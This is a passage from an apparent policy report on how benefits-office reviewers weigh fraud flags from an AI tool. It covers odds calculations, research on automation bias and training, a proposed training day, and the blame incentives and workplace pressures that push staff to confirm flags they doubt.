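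Suppose she finds a tenancy agreement that names two tenants, and that half of the fraudulent claims in her queue come with such an agreement but only 5% of the honest ones do, perhaps because a partner has since moved out. The ratio is 50 / 5 = 10, so the odds of fraud become 8,000 to 4,950, and the probability rises from 13.9% to about 62%. Trainees may find it easier to count people. About 400 of the 800 frauds and 248 of the 4,950 honest claimants have two names on the agreement, so 400 of these 648 people are frauds. That is a good reason to open an inquiry, but not to stop anyone's rent support.

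If the agreement names only the claimant, the ratio is 50 / 95, or 0.53, and the probability of fraud falls to 7.8%. The agreement makes an already unlikely fraud less likely, but it doesn't clear her, because many frauds have one too.

The woman who asked for help with her rent has a score in the lower band, so her odds before anyone reads the file are 200 to 3,960, a probability of 4.8%. An agreement with two names would raise that to only about 34%. The band's rate already accounts for the tool's flag, so the reviewer should use that rate instead of the 13.9% average.

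These percentages are invented, and a reviewer will rarely know the real ratio precisely. She can still ask how often she would see such a document if the claimant were cheating and how often if he or she were honest. If the two answers are about the same, the document doesn't help her decide between them, however suspicious it looks.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The reviewer has to compare fraudulent claims with honest ones among the *flagged* claims. If the tool flagged a group of claims because the address register lists a second adult, every claim in the group has a second name on the register, fraudulent or not. The likelihood ratio of finding that name is therefore 100 / 100, or 1, so finding it doesn't change the odds of fraud.

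But a reviewer who opens the register and sees the name can easily feel that she has confirmed the flag. If she gives the entry the same weight as the flag, she multiplies the odds by 16 again, even though she has learned nothing new. The odds rise from 16:99 to 256:99, a probability of 72%, so she now thinks that fraud is more likely than not.

Partial overlap is harder to spot. For example, letters for the former tenant may still arrive at the address. The model never used them, but his moving out without telling anyone would explain both the letters and the register entry. If such letters turn up in 60% of the flagged frauds and 40% of the flagged honest claims, the ratio is 1.5, and the probability of fraud rises from 13.9% to 19.5%. A reviewer used to ordinary claims, where letters for a second adult may be much rarer, would probably give them too much weight.

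A trainer could hand out the left-hand column of this table and ask trainees to fill in the rest.

| Item | Connection with the flag | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the address register | The model used it | Nothing |
| Housing department record that copies the register | It is the same entry in another database | Nothing |
| Letters for the former tenant | One innocent event could explain both | A little |
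| Neighbour's reply to a question that mentions the suspicion | The flag shaped the reply | Little or nothing |
| Tenancy agreement | It has a separate origin | Possibly a lot, in either direction |

### What trials of training have found

A course may lead reviewers to dismiss more flags without making them any better at choosing which ones. To tell whether it has, an office has to measure separately how often people follow correct output and how often they follow wrong output. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on interfaces rather than training, reports both rates for an AI that gave correct advice 75% of the time. With one version of the interface, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. In both cases they followed correct advice about 1.2 times as often as wrong advice, so the interface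 changed how much they relied on the AI but hardly affected their ability to tell good advice from bad.

The compliant reviewer described earlier confirms 98% of the true flags and 90% of the false ones. A course that only made her more suspicious of the flags might halve both rates, which would have the same effect as randomly dismissing half the flags she would have confirmed. She would then pursue about 2,230 fewer honest claimants but miss another 392 frauds, and the precision of her confirmed flags would still be 15%.

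In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, which affected experts as well as novices. They attributed both automation bias and complacency to how people allocate attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts. That explanation makes their conclusion about training plausible, because a training session doesn't give a reviewer more attention for the fortieth file of the day.

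In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, the text did not significantly reduce this, and it made students more likely to ignore correct advice.

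Urging people to be sceptical has not worked well either. Peters and Scharlau asked participants to classify images with AI advice that got worse during the experiment. TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, reports in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* that the call for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to lower it.

The most encouraging trial involved practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups at the workshop, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. In the test, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with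 a suggested prompt, but half of these prompts left out important information without the pupils knowing.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop group rejected more poor prompts but did not reject significantly more good ones. This is the pattern an office should hope for, but the direct test of whether the workshop affected the two kinds of prompt differently was not significant (p = 0.228). The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are better evidence, because they tracked prompt quality more closely in the workshop group (p = 0.012). That group also got modestly higher marks for its final answers.

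The school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the tested groups may have differed before the workshop. The test came only two days after the workshop, and Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies of retention. An office can't assume from this trial that training will still have an effect months later.

People who have practised evaluating a language model's output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, which compared trained physicians who received some wrong recommendations from a language model with others who received only correct ones. The trial enrolled 44 people, whose earlier training had to include hands-on practice in evaluating such output, according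 to the trial registry entry, DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk at a Saudi university, though the abstract gives the comparison group as physicians without AI. Because every participant was trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

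The same abstract reports that an AI literacy intervention raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points, which would be an unusually large gain for a course. This may refer to the trial in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which all 60 physicians received training and only their access to a language model varied. If so, the gain came from using the model rather than from the training.

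### Whether experience does the same job

Experienced staff need training too. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced readers, who had not seen the tool fail in the first ten cases, still got most of the affected images wrong.

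*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The rate of automation bias, which the study defined as following incorrect advice, was 3.9% among cadets and 9.0% among the public. But the cadets were no more likely to accept correct advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The study did not test a training course, so the difference could come from the academy's training or from the kind of person who applies there.

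Benefits reviewers may be less prone to automation bias than the participants in many of these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. But benefits reviewers can also face pressure from managers to clear cases quickly, which online workers do not.

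### A one-day course

The trials suggest that practice works better than explanation, and that practice on the tool's own mistakes works better than general warnings. The following combination would take one seven-hour day of training, but nobody has tested it.

| Part | What trainees do | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Local precision and base rate | Draw slips from a box that represents 100 flags, 14 fraudulent and 86 honest | 45 |
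| Odds and the model's data | Work through three claims and mark the evidence that the model already used | 60 |
| Known failure types | Match old flags from the audit to their innocent causes | 45 |
| Practice claims | Decide 14 shortened claims and get feedback after each | 210 |
| Written decisions | Write up one dismissal and one confirmation | 60 |

The course should teach precision and base rate using the office's own figures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) questions what a benchmark accuracy of 85% would mean to an everyday user, and recommends simpler summaries of the performance people can expect. A trainee who draws six honest claimants in a row from a box of slips will probably remember the base rate better than one who reads it on a slide. The trainer can then fill a second box for the lower band, with slips for 5 fraudulent claimants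 and 95 honest ones.

The trainer needs actual examples of mistaken flags from the audit, such as former tenants, children away at university, and a person the register lists under two spellings. Trainees should also see what real fraud looks like in the same kind of file, or they will learn to explain away every flag.

**Practice claims.** Two of the 14 claims should be fraudulent, to match the real rate of about one in seven. A set that was half fraud would teach trainees to expect far too much fraud. Each practice file contains the evidence that settles the case, so trainees don't have to guess. The wrong flags should start with the first claim, because Dratsch and colleagues built up the radiologists' trust by giving them ten correct suggestions in a row.

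The trainer has to score the two frauds separately from the 12 honest claims. Otherwise, someone who dismissed all 14 unread would have an overall score of 86% and look like an excellent reviewer. Two frauds are too few to judge one person, so the trainer should pool the whole group's results to see whether the course is helping people distinguish fraud from honest claims.

**Feedback.** In ordinary work a reviewer may never learn whether she was right. A claim disappears from her queue once she dismisses the flag, and the fraud team may take months to investigate a flag she confirms. In the classroom she can find out within minutes, while she still remembers her reasons. The trainer should go over her reasoning even when her answer was correct, since she may have dismissed the flag on an honest claim because she dislikes the software.

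**Written decisions.** Many people find it easier to write "confirmed" than to explain why they are overruling a computer, and a practised form of words removes some of that difficulty. A good dismissal might read:

> The form lists one adult and the register lists two. The tenancy agreement names only the claimant. The landlord confirmed by phone that the previous tenant left in February. No action is needed unless a new name appears at the address.

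A good dismissal note includes the discrepancy, the evidence from outside the register and what would justify another look. A note that read only "Flag seems wrong" would leave the next official with nothing to check. Trainees should write confirmations to the same standard and at the same length.

The training day would take four reviewers a total of 28 hours, a little over 1% of the 2,396 hours the office spends on its flags in the file-first order. A half-day refresher with new claims after three months would show whether the effect has lasted. The office should also repeat the part on precision whenever it changes the model or the threshold, because the old figures will no longer apply.

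A questionnaire at the end of the day would be a poor test of the training. In the French school, pupils' answers about their use of AI did not reliably predict their behavior. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. A reviewer who leaves the course feeling immune to automation bias may be worse off than before.

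Training cannot fix every reason people leave an AI's errors uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its errors if they had a favourable view of AI or if a correction took extra effort. Training might change their view of AI, but reducing the effort requires a better screen.

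### Following the tool when it fits a stereotype

A reviewer can be sceptical on average and still trust the flags about some groups too much. One way this can happen is selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it by giving people predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Participants showed no sign of automation bias, since they did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

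Civil servants did not show this pattern in a third study, conducted soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of families, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination, but officials may also have been careful because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. Even if awareness did make the difference, months of national news coverage are a much stronger treatment than an hour in a classroom.

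The office's averages would not reveal the problem. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged claimants belong to a minority. A reviewer who dismisses 95% of the false flags on the majority and 85% of those on the minority dismisses 90% overall, the same as the good reviewer. But a wrongly flagged claimant from the minority is three times as likely to face an inquiry (15% against 5%).

The odds calculation lets trainers discuss bias without accusing anyone. A reviewer who finds a flag more convincing because of a foreign surname is multiplying the odds by a ratio that nobody has measured. If the model used nationality, or something closely related to it, she is also counting the same information twice. As an exercise, the trainer can give half of the group a file with one surname and the other half the same file with a different surname, then show everyone the two dismissal rates. Results from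 a small class will be noisy, so the trainer should combine results from several courses before drawing conclusions.

There is no good evidence yet that such an exercise changes later decisions. It is probably more dependable to replace names with labels such as "Tenant A" until the reviewer has recorded her provisional judgement, because this doesn't require her to notice her own bias. The labels still let her see whether two documents name the same person.

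### What managers and later recipients need to know

Training a reviewer does little good if her manager thinks most flags are right. Managers should also do the exercise with the slips, then estimate how many of 100 flags a good reviewer would dismiss. The answer for this office is 79. Managers should also try a few practice claims at the pace they set for their staff.

Recipients need less training, perhaps a single page and half an hour. A housing officer has to know what each status on the record allows her to do, and that a confirmed flag is not proof. She may also count the same evidence twice. If her database copies the address register behind the flag, she will find the second adult there too and may wrongly conclude that two departments independently suspect the claimant.

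Police officers, prosecutors and judges should ask which picture or records the software searched, what evidence came from elsewhere, whether anyone obtained that evidence by showing a witness the match, and who reached the finding.

### The AI literacy duty in Article 4

European law requires some training of this kind but sets a low standard. Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Parliament and Council of the EU replaced this in an amending law of July 2026 with a duty to take "measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, nobody has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the recitals, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

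The duty remains binding, and law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it "mandatory but measured". The duty took effect in its new form on 27 July 2026 and covers AI systems generally, so the benefits office can't wait for the postponed high-risk rules. The measures must take account of what staff already know, the context in which they use the system and the people on whom they use it. This suggests training the office's staff on its own flags and claimants instead of giving them a general introduction to AI.

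The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. In the meantime, an office that sent its staff an explanatory text like the one in Puppart and Aru's trial could plausibly argue that it had complied. The stricter training requirement in Article 26(2) applies only once the high-risk rules take effect.

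## Why reviewers confirm flags they doubt

A well-trained reviewer can read a claimant's file, conclude that the flag is probably wrong and confirm it anyway. She does this because wrongly dismissing a flag could harm her more than wrongly confirming one, regardless of how much each mistake would harm the office or the claimant. This is not automation bias, because she doesn't believe the flag.

### The blame threshold

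Let *p* be the probability that a flag is true, given what the reviewer knows. Let C_false be the cost of a wrongful confirmation and C_miss the cost of a wrongful dismissal. If she confirms, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If she dismisses, it is *p* × C_miss. Confirming is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold for confirming a flag depends only on how many times worse a missed fraud is than a needless inquiry. If the office counts a miss as twice as bad, its threshold is 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. If the reviewer expects 20 times as much blame for a miss, her threshold is 1 / (1 + 20), or 4.8%. An average flag has a 13.9% chance of being fraud, which is between the two thresholds, so the office would do better if she dismissed it, but she is safer confirming it.

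The table shows the cheaper choice at several cost ratios. The last column uses the flags that the good reviewer dismisses after reading the file. Of those 4,535 flags, 80 are fraud.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a wrongful confirmation | Threshold | Average flag (13.9%) | Lower-band flag (4.8%) | Flag the good reviewer dismisses (1.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Dismiss | Dismiss | Dismiss |
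| 10 | 9.1% | Confirm | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| 20 | 4.8% | Confirm | About equal | Dismiss |
| 60 | 1.6% | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm |

Good evidence gives a reviewer some protection. Even at 20 to 1, she can safely dismiss a flag once the evidence lowers the probability to 1.8%. Blame harms her decisions most when the file contains little evidence. For an average flag, a tenancy agreement that names only the claimant lowers the probability to 7.8%, which is well below the office's threshold but still above hers.

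The ratio of 20 is invented, but a reviewer's ratio could easily be high because a wrongful confirmation may do her almost no harm. The fraud team finds no fraud and closes the inquiry, and the claimant bears the worry and delay. The threshold approaches zero as C_false does.

The office's own ratio may also be lopsided. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six American systems and argues that the decisive question is who bears the consequences of the algorithm's errors. Managers can count money saved and violations detected within a budget year, but they struggle to count harm prevented. Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of people. The state switched it on with one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. The 33% threshold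 applies only to an office that counts harm to claimants among its own losses.

### Blame after a missed case

People blame a professional more for a miss if a tool had flagged the case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public act as jurors in two invented malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

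| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | One third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the AI's flag raised the share of participants siding with the patient by about a third compared with no AI. If a reviewer's expected blame for a miss rose in the same proportion, a ratio of 2 would become about 2.7, and her threshold for confirming a flag would fall from 33% to 27%. That drop alone would not make her confirm an average flag. However, the experiment measured blame only for misses, not for unnecessary scans. It also didn't measure how much blame radiologists expect, which may exceed what a jury would assign.

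Telling participants the error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist, including when the radiologist had contradicted the AI. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right. The audit figure on the rewritten flag ("571 of 600 flags in this band were not fraud") may therefore protect the reviewer as well as inform her. If a claim she dismissed turns out to be fraudulent, she can use the figure to show that dismissing it was reasonable at the time.

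The order of work affects blame too. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up study in which 282 participants judged a similar case. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan only after the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after, according to Penn State. A benefits reviewer who recorded a provisional judgement before opening the flag would have similar evidence of care. AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

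Disagreeing with AI can look reasonable. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

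| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted non-standard advice | Rejected non-standard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups thought less of a doctor who rejected its advice. But rejecting it also meant departing from standard care, so the lower rating may partly reflect the choice of dose. When the AI's advice was non-standard, ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. A benefits office can give its reviewers something like a standard of care by writing down which evidence justifies a dismissal, because a reviewer who follows the office's rule is less exposed than one who relies on her own judgement against the software's.

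Some radiologists worry about overriding AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the tool, and 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. Most respondents reported neither problem, and the survey did not establish whether those who worried overrode the tool less often. *Radiologist burnout* adds that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. Hospitals can use these images to learn from disagreements, but a patient's lawyer can also use them to see what the radiologist dismissed.

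### Written reasons required only for disagreeing

A written reason is a small burden, but the reviewer bears it whether or not her dismissal is right. If *e* is that extra cost, confirming becomes cheaper when

*p* > (C_false − *e*) / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a reviewer agrees with the office that a wrongful dismissal is twice as bad as a wrongful confirmation, and she minds writing the reason for a dismissal half as much as she minds a wrongful confirmation. Her threshold for confirming a flag falls from 33% to 17%. If she minds the two equally, it falls to zero, and she is better off confirming even the weakest flag. If both decisions require a reason of the same length, the extra effort cancels out and the threshold returns to 33%.

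The UK Home Office has a rule of this kind for IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), a tool that picks out people's records and recommends what action an official should consider next. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group Privacy International obtained after a year of freedom of information requests, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance. The group argues that these features push officials towards accepting, especially when they have a backlog.

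The *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, includes the Home Office's answer. The department said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that staff "are encouraged to reject the recommendation where they deem the action is not appropriate". It added that accepting a recommendation does not by itself start the action, because an official must still enter it in another system. It also said that IPIC applies rules and "is not trained", although Privacy International calls it an AI tool.

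Having no agreement targets removes one source of pressure, but it doesn't make accepting and rejecting equally easy. The department gives up nothing by encouraging officials to reject, while the official has to spend time on the explanation in every case. The regulator accepted the Home Office's description of the tool, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold information, not whether the review worked.

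Asking officials to explain rejections is useful because it shows the people who maintain the tool where it goes wrong. But an organisation with clients affected by the tool says, in a statement published by Privacy International, that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. Someone facing enforcement action then can't tell what the official checked. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the regulator on 18 August 2025, argues that some of these decisions may in effect be solely automated. To tell how much it matters that officials must explain only rejections, the Home Office would have to compare acceptance rates with and without that rule.

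### A supervisor's approval and agreement targets

Requiring a supervisor's signature adds a larger burden to each dismissal. The reviewer has to find the supervisor, defend her view and risk a refusal, and she draws attention to herself even if she gets the signature. The Allegheny hotline described earlier had such a rule for reports marked as mandatory, but the study can't separate the rule's effect from the label's, because the two always came together.

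US Senator Ed Markey told a committee hearing that some nurses cannot override clinical software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away", according to MeriTalk. He also said that employers had penalised healthcare workers for disagreeing with an algorithm. He was introducing a bill to protect such workers, and MeriTalk's report names no hospital. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, California legislator Liz Ortega describes a "double bind" in which staff are blamed if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. If she is right, C_false is not zero for these workers, but they also risk retaliation for overrides that are correct.

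Agreement targets also push reviewers to confirm flags they doubt, even when no one rejects a particular dismissal. The best-known allegation of such a target concerns naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth that manages rehabilitation care for older patients. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%, and that staff who exceeded the limit risked discipline.

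For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average over many patients, a case manager could justify a longer stay for one patient only by shortening another's. UnitedHealth said that it uses the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions. It said that physicians make those decisions under Medicare's criteria. The company did not address the earlier step, when a case manager chooses whether to recommend more days.

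The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims but let them proceed with claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

If a benefits office demanded 99% agreement with the software, its reviewers could dismiss only 57 of the 5,750 flags, although 4,950 are wrong. Managers may set such a target for a good reason, such as making sure that similar claims are treated alike. But they could measure consistency by giving two reviewers the same file, which doesn't reward either for agreeing with the software.

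### Time quotas and the fear of standing out

A quota that counts only completed claims can penalize reviewers for dismissing flags if dismissals take longer. Suppose that each reviewer handles 16 claims a day, and that only a dismissal requires an extra note, which takes five minutes. A good reviewer who dismisses 79% of her flags spends about 63 minutes a day on these notes, while a compliant reviewer who dismisses 9% spends about seven. The compliant reviewer could review two more claims in the time she saves, so she looks more productive.

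Quotas also increase the effect of the fear of blame. A reviewer with enough time can phone the landlord and bring the probability down to 1 or 2%, which is low enough to dismiss the flag safely even at a ratio of 20. If she has to stop after ten minutes, the probability for many of her flags will stay between her own threshold and the office's, and she will confirm them.

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but reportedly did so in only 0.58% of cases. Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, reported that clerks lacked time, feared repercussions from their supervisors and thought the computer was more objective. The government abandoned the profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against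 its legal basis.

At the Polish rate of 0.58%, the benefits office's reviewers would dismiss 33 of their 5,750 flags. But the Polish system gave everyone a profile instead of picking out suspects. And without an independent measure of how many profiles were wrong, we can't tell from that rate how many profiles the clerks should have changed.

A reviewer who dismisses a flag stands out when almost nobody else does. If a fraud slips through after the whole team has confirmed such flags for years, the team can blame the tool or the procedure, but if one reviewer dismissed the flag, the file records her name. The fear of being singled out can sustain itself, because each reviewer who confirms a doubtful flag makes the next dismissal look stranger. There is little direct evidence on how strong this fear is.

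### Albright's study of bail recommendations

A recommendation can change a decision even if it contains no new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this with about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Court staff scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges decided over the phone whether to require money for release, and could hear the risk level but not the score.

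In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release everyone at low or moderate risk without requiring money, but the way risk levels were calculated did not change. If recommendations affected judges only by informing them about risk, this one should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. If the recommendation also reduced the blame for releasing someone who later offended, more judges should have released people without requiring money.

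Such releases rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low and moderate risk, and did not rise in the same way for high risk. But the law also made judges consider the risk level, which they could previously ignore, so some of the increase could come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time.

To remove that part, Albright compared people whose scores fell just above or below a boundary between risk levels. The table shows how many percentage points more often judges released people on the lower-risk side without requiring money bail.

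| Boundary | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| High and moderate, where the recommendation began | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| Moderate and low, with the same recommendation on both sides | 7.9 | 9.9 |

At the boundary between high and moderate risk, the gap grew by 6.2 points. Crossing the other boundary had 80% as much effect before the law as after (7.9 / 9.9), which suggests that judges considered the risk level in about 80% of cases before they had to. After correcting for the other 20%, Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation itself at 4.6 to 6.2 points. Judges released only 16% of people just above the high-moderate boundary without requiring money, so this is an increase of 30 to 40%.

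She also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these people were low risk, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's figures are good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk, but weaker evidence that it worked by shielding them from blame. She infers the shielding from her model, in which a decision can harm a judge only by damaging their reputation, and supports it with anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people. Kentucky's judges may also have deferred to the legislature, or taken the law to show how much risk the public would accept. They also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The paper had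 not finished peer review in December 2025, when Albright listed it as under revision for a journal.

An American Constitution Society (2018) account of reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found that they had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This may be compatible with Albright's result, because Albright measured whether judges required money for release, not how many people ended up in jail. Still, the variation suggests that a recommendation gives some decision-makers valuable protection from blame but matters little to others.

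Kentucky's recommendation made lenient decisions easier, whereas the benefits office's old message, "Recommended action: suspend payment", made them harder. Once the office removes that line, reviewers can no longer use it to defend confirming a flag. The office can also give reviewers a way to defend dismissing one, for example with a written rule that they should take no action if the landlord confirms that the previous tenant has left.

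### Whether reviewers agree because the tool is usually right

Reviewers may confirm most flags because the tool is usually right. If 95% of its flags were right, a reviewer should confirm nearly all of them, whether or not they were afraid to dismiss one. Accuracy can't explain routine agreement in the benefits office, where six flags in seven are wrong, but it could explain high agreement elsewhere.

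Research on bail gives this explanation some support. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges worked in one US city between 2016 and 2020, and a small fraction of them outperformed the algorithm. A judge who overrides badly would do better to agree more often. But the result doesn't show why judges agree, and pressure to agree would also suppress the useful overrides of the few who outperform the algorithm.

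Elections can help researchers separate fear of blame from trust in a tool's accuracy, because they change the blame judges face without changing the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants missed court or offended again. Accuracy can't explain this pattern, but the judges may simply have become tougher, since the finding concerns recommendations to detain. If they also became more likely to follow recommendations to release, there would be a stronger case that they were using the tool to protect themselves from blame.

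A benefits office can collect similar data. The table shows what each explanation predicts. One possible explanation is that reviewers sincerely trust a poor tool.

| What the office measures | The tool is usually right | Reviewers trust it too much | Reviewers want cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of confirmed flags that an independent audit finds true | High | Low | Low |
| Reviewers' private estimates for the flags they confirm | High and accurate | High and inaccurate | Low |
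| Confirmations after a publicised miss, with the tool unchanged | Little change | Little change | Rise |
| Confirmations once both decisions need the same written reason | Little change | Little change | Fall |

The most direct test is private estimates. The office could ask each reviewer to write down how likely she thinks each flag is to be true, then find the probability at which she switches from dismissing to confirming. If she switches at 8%, she is acting as if a miss were 11.5 times as bad as a wrongful confirmation (92 / 8). Reviewers will distort their estimates if a manager can read them, so someone outside their management chain should collect them and report only the totals.

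A publicised miss is harder to interpret, because a reviewer may reasonably conclude that fraud is more common than she thought. A trial of the reason-giving rule avoids this problem. For several months, the office could randomly assign each reviewer, week by week, to explain either only her dismissals or her confirmations as well. With about 2,875 flags under each rule, chance alone would rarely change the confirmation rate by more than three percentage points. Each reviewer should work under both rules, because individual differences in a team of four could otherwise hide the effect. If confirmations fell when reviewers had to explain both decisions, the office should check a sample of the additional dismissals, since reviewers may also have started dismissing true flags.

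## Writing protections for reviewers who dismiss flags

A reviewer may worry about what her manager will do if she dismisses a flag and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, even after a benefits office drops the targets and one-sided paperwork that push reviewers to confirm flags they doubt. A verbal assurance that the office trusts her judgement won't help her much if that happens. Lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento have each drafted written protection for people in similar jobs. Only the European version has become law, and it does not cover a benefits office, so the office has to write its own. The three texts are useful models because they differ in whom they protect and from what.

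### The EU Platform Work Directive

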